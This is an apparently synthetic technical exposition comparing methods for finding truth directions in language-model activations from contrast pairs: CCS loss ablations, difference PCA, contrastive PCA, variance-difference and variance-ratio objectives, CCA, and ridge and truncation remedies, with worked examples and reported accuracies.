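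CCS probes fitted to the same data from different starting points vary in direction as well as accuracy. Fry and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.78 between the directions, and only 0.53 in GPT-Neo, a small text-generating model.

### Removing one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem suspected that the two-part loss might be behind the instability. They removed each term in turn on five datasets where CCS had been reliable. Their confidence term, which comes from earlier work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, treats the two ends alike: it is the square of the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−. They also left out the bias. Average accuracies in per cent:

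| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency only, trivial solution excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

The consistency probe thus works almost as well without its consistency term, but hardly works without its confidence term. Burns and colleagues had warned that the confidence term alone has a trivial solution, in which every score is far to the same side of zero. A probe without a bias can't reach that solution on centred activations, because their average score is zero along every direction.

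The last column tests the original reason for the confidence term, which was to keep the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. This can happen if the vector w shrinks to zero or points in a direction along which the training data don't vary. Schouten and Bloem prevented the first by fixing the length of w at 1 and the second by removing the directions without variation. Accuracy didn't change, so the confidence term must do something else.

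Their explanation is that the confidence term favours directions of high variance. A probability close to 0 or 1 requires a score far from zero, and if w has a fixed length, scores are large only along directions in which the activations vary widely. They checked this on the IMDB reviews by comparing the fitted vectors with the principal components of the activations. With the confidence term alone, the average cosine with the first component was above 0.5. With the consistency term alone, the vectors were nearly orthogonal to the first few components, and CCS lay between the two. Favouring high variance helps on these datasets because the pairs were written to differ in truth, so truth is one of the things that vary most, especially at the answer token.

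Counting dimensions gives a second reason why consistency alone is weak evidence of a truth direction. In the earlier case of 600 pairs, the centred activations can span up to 1,198 dimensions, but the 600 sums span at most 599. That leaves 599 dimensions in which the activations vary but the two scores of every training pair cancel exactly. Any direction in that space has a consistency loss of zero, whether or not it is related to truth. Gradient descent can stop at one of these directions close to its random start. This would explain accuracies of 60% to 70%, which are about what random directions achieved in the experiments of Fry and colleagues.

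### The consistency term as a variance

For small scores, the consistency term reduces to the matrices S and M. Write z+ = w'x+ and z− = w'x− for the two scores, without a bias. Close to zero the function σ is nearly a straight line:

σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4.

Adding the two probabilities and subtracting one gives

p+ + p− − 1 ≈ (z+ + z−) / 4.

The consistency loss is the average square of this. The activations are centred, so the average square of z+ + z− is the variance of the sums along w, which is w'(S + M)w. Hence

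average consistency loss ≈ w'(S + M)w / 16.

Used alone, the term can give noise a lower loss than truth. Suppose the earlier four-feature example also has a coordinate of pure noise, with variance 0.01 and no correlation between the members of a pair. For a vector of length 1 along a single feature, w'(S + M)w equals 2v(1 + r), which is 0.2 for truth and 0.02 for the noise. The noise has a tenth of the loss only because its variance is so small.

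Dividing by w'Sw, the total variance of the two members along w, removes this advantage. The ratio is 1 + r, which is 0.1 for truth and 1 for the noise. Schouten and Bloem call the property that matters *relative* contrast consistency, meaning that the sums vary little compared with the activations. The confidence term brings this about indirectly by forcing the scores up to a certain size, since a vector long enough to give the noise large scores also gives it large sums. The correction is imperfect because a direction with high variance reaches that size sooner and keeps an advantage even when another feature reverses more reliably. Relative consistency can also favor the wrong feature, as the faint feature in the example has a ratio of 0.01, which is better than truth's.

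The approximation holds only for small scores. It is accurate to within 1% for scores of 0.15 and −0.1, but it gives twice the true consistency loss for the worked pair's 1.5 and −1, and about a hundred times the true loss for 4.5 and −3. Training makes the scores larger. If m is the larger of the two scores in absolute size, the symmetric confidence term is about 1/4 − m/4 for small scores. This term falls linearly with the length of w, while the consistency term grows with the square of that length, so lengthening a short w can always lower the loss. The confidence term also depends on an average of absolute values, which is not a variance, and no choice of S and M reproduces it.

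When w is very long, nearly all probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The loss then approaches the share of pairs whose two members fall on the same side of zero, regardless of how far each is from zero. An objective built from S and M, such as the variance-difference objective, is therefore not equivalent to the CCS loss, and only experiments can show whether it finds the same directions.

### Weighing sums against differences

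Fry and colleagues had proposed a replacement two years earlier. They reasoned that CCS pushes the two scores of a pair apart, but that this fails if both scores are far out on the same side, where σ is flat and the probabilities are almost equal. So the differences should be large and the sums small. Their midpoint-displacement loss, for a vector w of length 1, is

(λ − 1)·(mean square of the differences) + λ·(mean square of the sums),

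with λ between 0 and 1. For centred activations, the two mean squares are w'(S − M)w and w'(S + M)w. Multiplying out gives

w'Mw + (2λ − 1)·w'Sw.

The best w is then the eigenvector of M + (2λ − 1)S with the smallest eigenvalue, though Fry and colleagues searched for it by gradient descent. At λ = 0, minimizing the loss is equivalent to difference PCA, and at λ = 1/2 only M remains. At λ = 1, the loss is the variance of the sums, which is the consistency term without the factor of 1/16.

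They chose λ in two ways. The first was to maximise the cosine with 20 CCS probes. The best λ was always between 0.90 and 0.99, and the average cosine was 0.63, compared with 0.17 for difference PCA and 0.78 between CCS probes. At λ = 0.98, a direction has a negative loss only if the sums vary less than about a fiftieth as much as the differences. Among directions that meet this condition, those with more variance have a lower loss, which agrees with Schouten and Bloem's later finding. The similarity to CCS probes is good evidence that CCS balances sums against differences, although a cosine of 0.63 corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees.

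The second way of choosing λ was to maximise accuracy on the labelled training data. This gave an average test accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 71.8% for the first way and 71.1% for CCS. Much of the gain came from a few cases where CCS had failed outright, such as news topics in DeBERTa, where accuracy rose from 50% to 82.5%. The best λ was often close to 0 or 1, depending on the dataset.

In the four-feature example, the loss picks out sentiment when λ is below 0.85, truth when it is between 0.85 and about 0.95, and the faint feature when it is higher. We can't tell from the unlabelled data that the middle range is the right one. Fry and colleagues think a few labelled examples might be enough to set λ for a given dataset.

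## Replacing the probe with contrastive PCA

Difference PCA, the case λ = 0 of Fry and colleagues' loss, is the simplest eigenvalue method for contrast pairs. As Burns and colleagues ran it, it takes four steps:

1. Centre the two sides of the pairs separately, as for CCS.
2. Subtract x− from x+ in every pair.
3. Compute the top principal component w of these differences.
4. Answer "Yes" if w'(x+ − x−) is positive, once someone has settled the sign of w.

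The method has no random start, so the same data always give the same direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists it among the most common ways to find the direction of a concept, whether to detect the concept in a text or to steer a model towards it.

### Variance and opposition in one number

Difference PCA has no explicit consistency term, but in 2024 Nora Belrose and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI found a reason its top component might follow truth. The variance of a − b equals Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b). The two variances act roughly like CCS's confidence term, and the covariance acts roughly like its consistency term. Because the terms are added together, a large variance can make up for a lack of opposition. If both scores have variance 1 and are exact opposites, the differences have variance 4. If both have variance 5 and a correlation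 of +0.5, the differences have variance 5. Difference PCA therefore ranks the second direction higher, even though the two scores in a pair tend to rise and fall together.

In the 2022 experiments, difference PCA had an average accuracy of 70.1% and CCS 71.2%. Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of such averages is at most about 0.8 points, so the gap is small, although both methods answered the same questions and a paired test could be more sensitive. Difference PCA did better on RoBERTa (65.7% against 62.1%) and worse on T5 (68.3% against 71.5%). Burns and colleagues also tried searching for directions along which the differences form two tight groups, one on each side of zero, and this method averaged 70.2%.

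These three objectives have different rationales but use the same pairs, and their results are about a point apart. This suggests that the results depend mostly on the pairs. If two texts differ in little except which one is true, truth will account for much of the difference between their activations, and almost any method that looks for large differences will find it. CCS sometimes did well even after training on a single pair. The bias term in CCS, which difference PCA lacks, cannot directly explain the remaining gap, because it doesn't affect whether p+ is larger than p−. If the pairs do matter most, it makes sense to try improving them before designing a new loss to find a better truth direction.

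However, logistic regression reached 83.7% on the same activations, so better directions existed. These experiments were also an easy test of the objective, because the texts ended in the answer, where truth tends to be one of the largest differences.

Another weakness of difference PCA, as Burns and colleagues point out, is that it depends on the arbitrary scale of the activations. If we double the activations along one direction and halve the weights that later layers apply to them, the network's outputs stay the same but the variance along that direction quadruples. Difference PCA may then return a different direction.

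### Contrastive PCA

Ordinary PCA often has the same problem, because the largest variation in a dataset may not be the interesting variation. In *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed using a second dataset to remove the uninteresting variation. In one test, they laid handwritten zeros and ones over photographs of grass. The first two principal components of the 5,000 images mainly described the grass, and the two digits were hard to tell apart in a plot. They then added a background dataset of grass without digits and looked for directions with high variance in the first dataset and low variance in the second.

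Let C₁ be the covariance matrix of the target data and C₂ that of the background. Contrastive PCA finds the vector w of length 1 that maximises

w'C₁w − α·w'C₂w,

which is the top eigenvector of C₁ − αC₂. With α = 2, the images formed two clusters, one for each digit.

At α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA on the target data. Raising α penalizes background variance more heavily. As α approaches infinity, the method selects the direction with the most target variance among those along which the background doesn't vary. Abid and colleagues prove that varying α yields exactly the directions for which no other direction has both more target variance and less background variance.

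The user has to choose the background and α. The background should contain the variation to be removed but not the pattern of interest. For example, healthy people from a similar population can serve as the background for cancer patients, because both groups vary by age and ancestry but only the patients vary by type of cancer. The match doesn't have to be exact, since photographs of the sky worked about as well as photographs of grass.

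Choosing α is harder. The default procedure of Abid and colleagues tries 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, groups those that give similar results and shows the user a scatterplot for each group. *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this procedure on photographs of happy and angry faces, with neutral photographs of the same people as the background. The procedure proposed two values of α. With α = 1.7, the first direction separated the happy faces from the angry ones. With α = 0.2, it separated people by skin colour, and the clusters were cleaner, so a user without labels could easily have picked the wrong plot. In one of the paper's simulations, α = 2.6 gave the right answer, but 2.2 and 3.0 did not.

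Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, also object that α can produce arbitrary results and that C₁ − αC₂, unlike a covariance matrix, may have negative eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues matter less when we want a single direction, because only the directions we keep need positive eigenvalues (Li, Jones and Engelhardt, 2020, *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*).

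A similar idea has worked on language models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that keeps directions along which a concept varies and suppresses those it shares with other classes of text. (The paper abbreviates the method to CCS, but it is unrelated to Contrast-Consistent Search.) When the experimenters planted an irrelevant topic in the training data, ordinary steering lost 46% of its effect, while the new method lost 12%. However, someone first has to sort the texts into classes.

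### Using the sums as the background

Contrast pairs supply their own background. Whatever the members of a pair share, such as their topic, cancels in the difference and doubles in the sum. A feature that reverses within the pair does the opposite. One can therefore use the differences as the target and the sums as the background, without a second dataset. Their covariance matrices are S − M and S + M, so contrastive PCA takes the top eigenvector of

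(S − M) − α(S + M) = (1 − α)S − (1 + α)M.

Three values of α give methods that people had proposed separately:

- At α = 0, the matrix is S − M, and the method is difference PCA.
- At α = 1, S drops out and leaves −2M. The method then finds the unit vector w that maximises −w'Mw, which is the variance-difference objective. Schouten and Bloem call it Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC).
- At the α where the top eigenvalue reaches zero, the top eigenvector maximises −w'Mw / w'Sw, which is the variance-ratio objective.

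The third case takes a little more work. The top eigenvalue is positive as long as some direction satisfies

w'(S − M)w > α·w'(S + M)w,

or in other words, as long as the variance of the differences along w is more than α times the variance of the sums. As α rises, the eigenvalue therefore reaches zero when α equals the largest such ratio, and the eigenvector at that point is the direction with this ratio. Wang, Chen and Giannakis (2017), in *DPCA*, show that the same holds for any target and background, provided that the background varies along every direction. Now write q for −w'Mw / w'Sw. Dividing both variances by w'Sw turns their ratio into (1 + q) / (1 − q). This rises with q, so the direction with the largest ratio is also the one with the largest q.

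de Oliveira and colleagues arrive at the same objective when they remove α from contrastive PCA. They maximise the target variance minus the background variance, divided by the sum of the two. With differences and sums, this becomes −2w'Mw / 2w'Sw.

With too few training pairs, there are directions along which the scores of every pair cancel exactly. The ratio is infinite along these directions, and the top eigenvalue stays positive however large α becomes. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) avoids this by replacing the background matrix C₂ with (1 − β)I + βC₂, where β is between 0 and 1, and maximising the ratio of target variance to this new background. Setting β = 0 gives PCA on the target, and β = 1 gives the original ratio. Values in between have the same effect as adding noise to the background, with variance (1 − β)/β in every direction.

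Fry and colleagues' loss also belongs to the family. Dividing (1 − α)S − (1 + α)M by 1 + α gives their objective with the sign reversed, where

λ = α / (1 + α).

The values of λ that best matched CCS probes, 0.90 to 0.99, correspond to α between 9 and 99. The method that matched CCS most closely in those experiments therefore weights variance in the sums 9 to 99 times as heavily as variance in the differences.

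### What the variance-difference objective measures

Schouten and Bloem reached the variance-difference objective in two ways. Along a good direction, the sums should vary less than the activations themselves, so one can subtract S from S + M, which leaves M, and take the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The differences should vary more than the activations, so one can also subtract S from S − M, which leaves −M, and take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. M and −M have the same eigenvectors, ranked in opposite order, so both methods give the same direction.

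The objective also has a geometric meaning. Suppose that x+ should be the mirror image of x−, with the mirror at right angles to a unit vector w. The mirror image of x− is x− − 2w(w'x−), and its squared distance from x+ is

‖x+ − x−‖² + 4(w'x+)(w'x−).

The first term doesn't depend on where the mirror is. The second averages 2w'Mw over all pairs, so the best-fitting mirror is the one whose w minimises w'Mw. Contrast Consistent Reflection, an earlier method by Schouten and colleagues, used the same mirror with unsquared distances. Schouten and Bloem show that squaring the distances gives the variance-difference objective.

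### The four features again

In the four-feature example, all the matrices in the family have the same eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues note that we then only need to compare the eigenvectors' scores, where each score is the target variance minus α times the background variance. The first two columns of numbers give the variances of the differences and of the sums, and the others give the scores. At α = 0, the score is the variance of the differences.

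| Feature | Differences | Sums | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 10 | Score, α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | −6.2 |
| Sentiment | 7.2 | 0.8 | 6.4 | −0.8 | −32.8 |
| Topic | 6 | 34 | −28 | −334 | −1,694 |
| Faint feature | 0.0398 | 0.0002 | 0.0396 | 0.0378 | 0.0298 |

Sentiment has the highest score when α is small. Truth overtakes it when 3.8 − 0.2α exceeds 7.2 − 0.8α, at α = 3.4/0.6, or about 5.7. Truth then leads until α reaches about 18.8, and the faint feature leads above that. These are the earlier ranges for λ, expressed in terms of α. The faint feature's score reaches zero at α = 199, so the variance-ratio objective selects it. Difference PCA and the variance-difference objective both select sentiment. None of these three methods finds truth in this example, although intermediate values of α, from about 5.7 to 18.8, do.

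Raising α from 0 to 1 helps exclude topic, whose score drops from 6 to −28. If the variance of topic had been 13 instead of 10, its score at α = 0 would have been 7.8, and difference PCA would have returned it. At α = 1 this can't happen, however large the variance. A feature has a positive score only if its correlation between the two members of a pair is below (1 − α)/(1 + α). This limit falls to zero at α = 1, the smallest weight that rules out every feature on which the members tend to agree. Setting α to 1 is therefore a reasonable default when there are no labels, but it doesn't help distinguish truth from sentiment, since both reverse between the members of a pair.

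Two practical problems arise at α = 1. The first is that some software ranks eigenvalues by absolute size, and EleutherAI warns that the largest by this measure may be negative. It is negative here, so such software would return the topic direction. The second is sampling error, which de Oliveira and colleagues identify as a source of bias towards directions with high variance. Suppose a feature has variance 100 and is uncorrelated between the members of a pair. With 600 pairs, the standard error of its estimated covariance is about 100/√600, or 4.1, so the standard error of its entry in −M is about 8.2. The entry for truth is only 1.8, so the irrelevant feature could easily have a larger entry by chance.

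As with λ, nothing in the unlabelled data shows which value of α is right. If truth had been the feature with variance 2 and correlation −0.8, and sentiment the one with variance 1 and correlation −0.9, S and M would be the same, but the right α would be below 5.7. No rule that chooses α from S and M alone can therefore be right in both cases. The range also depends on scale. If the variance of truth were 2 and everything else stayed the same, truth would already have the highest score at α = 0, with 7.6. Using β instead of α doesn't solve the problem. Truth then has the highest score when β is between about 0.68 and 0.998, but only someone who knew which feature was truth would know to choose β from that range.

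### The failure at the period

The choice between α = 0 and α = 1 can matter a lot on real activations. On the three datasets where Schouten and Bloem found that difference PCA fell almost to chance at the final period, the variance-difference objective did about as well as CCS. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Difference PCA | Best later component | Variance difference | CCS, median |
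|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 51 | 97 (second) | 99 | 98 |
| Number comparisons | 56 | 94 (fourth) | 93 | 92 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 92 (second) | 93 | 93 |

Picking out the right later component takes labels, whereas the variance-difference objective puts truth first without them.

Schouten and Bloem think that difference PCA probably found a direction with high overall variance. The definitions of the two methods support this. Let p be the direction from difference PCA and t the one from the variance-difference objective. Since p maximises w'Sw − w'Mw,

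p'Sp − t'St ≥ p'Mp − t'Mt.

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because t minimises w'Mw. The activations used for fitting therefore vary at least as much along p as along t. So difference PCA can miss the truth direction only by picking one with at least as much overall variance, though this doesn't tell us what that direction represents.

These results weaken the argument that the choice of pairs mostly determines whether a method finds the truth direction. With the same pairs, layer and token, accuracy on the cities dataset was 51% or 99% depending on the matrix. Good pairs ensure that truth reverses within each pair, but the objective must still rank truth above everything else that varies. At the answer token, where truth already has high variance, the two methods differed by at most five points on every dataset.

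The variance-difference objective also avoids CCS's dependence on the random start. It scored 82% on SNLI at the answer token, where single CCS runs differed by up to 41 points. But on EntailmentBank at the period it scored 89%, below the CCS median of 93%, and on COPA it stayed near chance because its top direction followed sentiment.

EleutherAI's earlier experiments are harder to reconcile with a preference for −M. The team gave separate weights to the variance term S and the opposition term −M, and added optional terms for labels and for giving paraphrases the same score. They used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob". They fitted the directions on easy questions in truthful contexts and tested them on harder questions in untruthful contexts. The settings with the highest AUROC averaged over all layers, 0.648, included the variance term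 and left out the opposition term. Difference PCA, which weights the two terms equally, reached 0.611, and the mean-difference direction, which uses labels, reached 0.63.

Leaving out M corresponds to α = −1, which is further from the variance-difference objective than difference PCA is, and would select topic in the four-feature example. But EleutherAI describes all the effects as small, and at the earliest layer where the answer was clearly readable, every setting that included variance worked well. The contrast pairs also put the answer in the text, whereas the models had been fine-tuned at the end of the question, so the activations were unlike those from training. The gains at the period are much larger, but they come from three datasets at one layer of one model. The case for −M is therefore strongest where some shared feature varies more than truth, and the EleutherAI results show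 that it does not always help elsewhere.

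## Scoring directions by correlation, as in canonical correlation analysis

The variance-difference objective scores a direction by a covariance, so a feature can score highest because it varies a lot rather than because it reverses reliably. In the four-feature example, sentiment scores higher than truth for this reason. Using a correlation instead removes the effect of how much a feature varies. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, is the standard way to find directions whose scores correlate.

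### Separate weights for the two members

CCA gives each side of the data its own weight vector. For contrast pairs, it looks for the a and b that maximise the correlation between a'x+ and b'x−. The lengths of a and b don't affect this correlation, so one can limit both variances to 1 and maximise the covariance instead, as *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) does. Write C₊ for Cov(x+), C₋ for Cov(x−) and C for Cov(x+, x−). The solutions satisfy

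Cb = ρC₊a

C'a = ρC₋b,

where ρ is the correlation. *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012) stacks a and b into one long vector, which turns the two equations into a single generalized eigenvalue problem. The matrix on the left has C and C' in its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere, and the matrix on the right has C₊ and C₋ on its diagonal.

If (a, b) is a solution with correlation ρ, then (a, −b) is a solution with correlation −ρ. Replacing b with −b and ρ with −ρ changes the sign of both sides of the first equation. In the second, the left side stays the same and the two sign changes on the right cancel.

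CCA is unsuitable for contrast pairs as it stands because it ignores the sign of a correlation. Topic has a correlation of +0.7 between the two members and truth has −0.9, but CCA can reverse b and get +0.9 for truth. It ranks features by the absolute value of their correlation, so topic would rank above truth if its correlation were +0.95. In the example, one could sort the features afterwards by checking whether a and b point the same way. In real activations, a and b may be quite different directions. The two scores would then measure different things, and it would make no sense to ask whether "the feature" agrees or reverses.

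### Tying the weights

Both members of a pair come from the same layer of the same model, so it is reasonable to expect truth to lie along the same direction in both. One can build this in by setting a = w and b = −w. The stacked eigenvalue problem maximises

2a'Cb / (a'C₊a + b'C₋b).

With tied weights, the numerator becomes −2w'Cw, which is −w'Mw, and the denominator becomes w'Sw. The result is the variance-ratio objective,

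q = −w'Mw / w'Sw,

and its solutions satisfy −Mw = qSw. Schouten and Bloem, who call it Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC), arrive at it by dividing the variance of the sums or of the differences by that of the activations. These ratios are 1 − q and 1 + q, so minimising the first and maximising the second give the same vector.

If the two members' scores have equal variance, q is minus their correlation. Otherwise, q is smaller in size than the correlation, because its denominator uses the average of the two variances, while the correlation's uses their geometric mean. For example, if the second member's score is always −2 times the first's, the correlation is −1 but q is 4/5. This lower value suits a truth direction, because the two scores should be equal in size as well as opposite in sign.

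Parra, Haufe and Dmochowski (2018), in *Correlated Components Analysis*, solve the same eigenvalue problem for repeated measurements, such as brain recordings from people watching the same film. They take the largest correlation because they want what the recordings share, whereas for contrast pairs one wants the most negative correlation. They also tested whether tying the weights reduces overfitting. In recordings of 18 people from 64 electrodes, separate weights required 216 numbers per component, even after a reduction to 12 dimensions per person, while tied weights required 64. Separate weights gave higher correlations on the data used for fitting, but tied weights did better on held-out data for four of the first five components. Tied weights work less well if the signal lies along different directions in different recordings.

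### Ignoring variance

In the four-feature example, each feature has the same variance in both members, so q equals −r. The table also gives the correlation that CCA finds with separate weights.

| Feature | w'Sw | w'Mw | Variance ratio q | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | −1.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 4 | −3.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Topic | 20 | 14 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| Faint feature | 0.02 | −0.0198 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

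Tying the weights ranks topic last, and dividing by the variance ranks truth above sentiment, which neither difference PCA nor the variance-difference objective did. But the faint feature has the highest score, 0.99, although it accounts for less than a thousandth of the variance.

The ratio ignores variance, so a direction with a variance of 0.01 has no advantage or disadvantage against one with a variance of 10. Faint directions tend to score highest because there are so many of them. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) notes that most of the variability in a deep network's activations lies in a small subspace, which leaves many noisy dimensions that can produce spuriously high correlations in CCA.

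It is debatable whether a score should ignore variance. Burns and colleagues objected to difference PCA because its result depends on the arbitrary scale of the activations. The variance ratio avoids this problem, because if an invertible matrix transforms all the activations, the best direction transforms with them and its score stays the same. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept that a network can compute the same outputs after such a change, but they argue that scale still carries information. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent, at least in the linear case, learns first along the input directions with the most variance. This supports giving variance some weight, but not as much as difference PCA gives it.

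### Too few pairs

The second failure is worse, because it can occur even if truth reverses more reliably than anything else. With few pairs and many dimensions, almost any way of labelling the pairs has some direction that gets a perfect score.

In a two-dimensional example with two pairs, the first members after centring are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and their partners are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Although the members of each pair point in nearly the same direction, w = (2, −5) gives the first pair scores of 1 and −1, and the second pair scores of −1 and 1. The ratio q is 1, its maximum.

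In general, when n pairs of activations have d coordinates and d is at least 2(n − 1), any numbers u₁, …, uₙ that add up to zero can be used as scores. Some w gives the first member of each pair i the score uᵢ and the second member the score −uᵢ.

To prove it, we write the requirement as 2n linear equations, one for each activation, in the d unknown coordinates of w. Each side of the data is centred, so its activations sum to zero, as do the required scores. The last equation for each side therefore follows from the other n − 1, and we can drop it, leaving 2(n − 1) equations. If the data are in general position, which here means that the remaining 2(n − 1) activations are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for any values on the right-hand side.

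Any labelling that gives +1 to half of the pairs and −1 to the other half sums to zero, so some direction reproduces it exactly, with q = 1. An unbalanced labelling also works if it uses both labels. Subtracting the average label from each one makes them sum to zero, and the difference between the two scores still has the right sign in every pair. Labels chosen by tossing a coin for each pair therefore get the same perfect score as the correct answers.

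At a width of 4,096, the condition holds for up to 2,049 pairs. From there up to 4,096 pairs, some directions always score perfectly, but there is no longer one for every labelling. With 3,000 pairs, for example, the scores of every training pair cancel exactly in 1,097 dimensions. Using separate weights for the two sides doubles the limit to 8,192 pairs, given 4,096 dimensions on each side and centred data. Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016), in *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, state that if the two sides together have more dimensions than there are samples, a number of correlations equal to the excess will be exactly 1, whatever the data. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved a more general result about arbitrary features for CCS.

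Both failures of the ratio have the same cause. If d is at least 2(n − 1), an invertible matrix can turn any n centred pairs in general position into any other n such pairs. An objective that is unchanged by invertible matrices must therefore have the same top score on both sets of pairs. Kornblith and colleagues similarly prove that, when comparing networks, a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between representations that are at least as wide as the number of examples.

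As pairs are added, the highest correlation that pure noise can reach falls only gradually. The next table shows this correlation for large samples, where y = d/n. With separate weights, it is 1 if y is 1/2 or more. If y is below 1/2, it is 2√(y(1 − y)), from a formula in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2023). With tied weights and y no greater than 1, it is √(y(2 − y)), which follows from the standard limit for the ratio of two sample covariance matrices.

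| Pairs per dimension | Separate weights | Tied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Three pairs per dimension means 12,288 pairs at a width of 4,096. With that many pairs, CCA with separate weights finds a correlation of 0.94 in pure noise, which is higher than the true correlation of a feature like truth in the example. If there is a single signal with a correlation of 0.9, the formulas of Bykhovskaya and Gorin predict that CCA will estimate it at 0.97. They also predict that the scores along the estimated direction will be about 24 degrees away from the correct scores, a correlation of 0.91. This angle doesn't shrink as the dataset grows unless the number of pairs per dimension grows too.

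### Ridge penalties and truncation

A ridge penalty adds a constant κ to each diagonal entry of S, so that the objective becomes

−w'Mw / (w'Sw + κw'w).

The denominator is now positive for every w except zero. Directions with a variance far above κ keep almost the same score, and directions far below it lose most of theirs. In the four-feature example:

| Feature | κ = 0 | κ = 0.02 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
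| Truth | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Topic | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Faint feature | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Truth has the highest score when κ is between about 0.002 and 0.57, and sentiment has the highest score when κ is larger. When κ is very large, the denominator is nearly κw'w, so directions are ranked as they are by the variance-difference objective. Increasing the penalty therefore changes the ranking from that of the ratio to that of the difference, as lowering α does in the contrastive PCA family, although the intermediate objectives differ.

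The ridge also breaks the ties that arise with few pairs. If a direction fits a balanced labelling exactly, with scores of 1 and −1, then w'Sw and −w'Mw both equal 2. The objective is then 2 / (2 + κw'w), which is highest for the labelling that needs the shortest w. In the two-pair example, w had a length of 5.4 because it had to magnify a small difference between the two members, and the ridge penalises such a vector heavily. Preferring a short w assumes that truth varies more than the other features that reverse equally well. The unlabelled data can't confirm this assumption or determine the right κ or α.

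The second remedy is truncation, which keeps only the leading principal components of the activations and solves the eigenvalue problem within them. This assumes that truth is among the components kept. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance. In the example, that rule keeps topic, sentiment and truth but drops the faint feature, so the method returns truth. A 90% rule would keep only topic and sentiment, and the method would return sentiment.

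Song and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a simulation. Two 20-dimensional datasets, observed 30 times, shared three signals with a variance of 1.5, and each also had two stronger signals of its own. Keeping five components gave the best estimates of the correlations. Keeping fewer lost part of the shared signal and made the estimates too low, while keeping more made them too high. Song and colleagues also prove that adding components raises every estimated correlation, so a higher estimate doesn't justify keeping more components.

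Truncation makes the method sensitive to scale, since rescaling the activations can change which components are kept. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that truncation also works only if there are comfortably more samples than retained dimensions. With 600 pairs and 100 components, the best score from noise is about 0.55 by the formula for tied weights, which is low enough to detect a feature that scores 0.9. If all 4,096 dimensions were kept, the best score from noise would be 1.

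### PCA++

Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, analyse a truncated variance ratio mathematically. Their data come in pairs that share a signal and differ in everything else, such as two photographs of the same digit against different backgrounds. They look for the direction w that maximises the covariance between the two members' scores, with the variance of one member's scores fixed at 1. They compare this with a simpler method, PCA+, which fixes the length of w instead.

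If we multiply x− by −1, a feature that reverses within a contrast pair becomes one that both sides share. With this change, PCA+ is the variance-difference objective, and PCA++ is the variance-ratio objective if the two sides have the same covariance matrix. The condition is necessary because PCA++ uses the variance of only one side.

The theory assumes Gaussian data in which the signal is identical in both members, while the backgrounds are independent of each other and at right angles to the signal. The noise has variance 1 in every direction. Wu and colleagues prove that PCA+ can fail under these conditions: with one signal and one background feature, the direction it finds turns away from the signal as the background's variance grows. For PCA++, they measure the error by the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated signal subspaces. As d and n grow with a fixed ratio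 c = d/n, the squared error approaches

1 − (1 − c/λ²) / (1 + c/λ),

where λ is the variance of the weakest signal. All the signal and background variances must be at least √c for the data to reveal them. The variance of the background doesn't appear in the formula. With λ = 10 and as many pairs as dimensions, the error is about 0.32, or 18 degrees.

The theorem requires only that we keep at least as many components as there are signals. However, if the background is stronger than the signal, its components come first, and truncation will cut the signal unless we keep enough components for both. In their main simulations, Wu and colleagues kept exactly as many components as there were signal and background features combined. The next table gives the errors for 500 pairs with five signals and five much stronger background features. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 means that some part of the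 signal was missed completely.

| Dimensions per pair | CCA | PCA++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

CCA collapses at 0.5 dimensions per pair, where perfect correlations become automatic by the earlier count. But comparing CCA with PCA++ is uneven, because only PCA++ used truncation, and without it PCA++ also got much worse as the number of dimensions increased. It is fairer to compare PCA++ with PCA+, which needs no matrix inverse. In a simulation with 0.4 dimensions per pair and a strong background, PCA+ had an error of 0.999 even with 5,000 pairs, while PCA++ had an error of 0.212. With a milder background, the error of PCA+ fell from 0.996 at 100 pairs to 0.222 at 5,000. The variance-difference objective is therefore vulnerable when uncorrelated features vary far more than truth and pairs are scarce.

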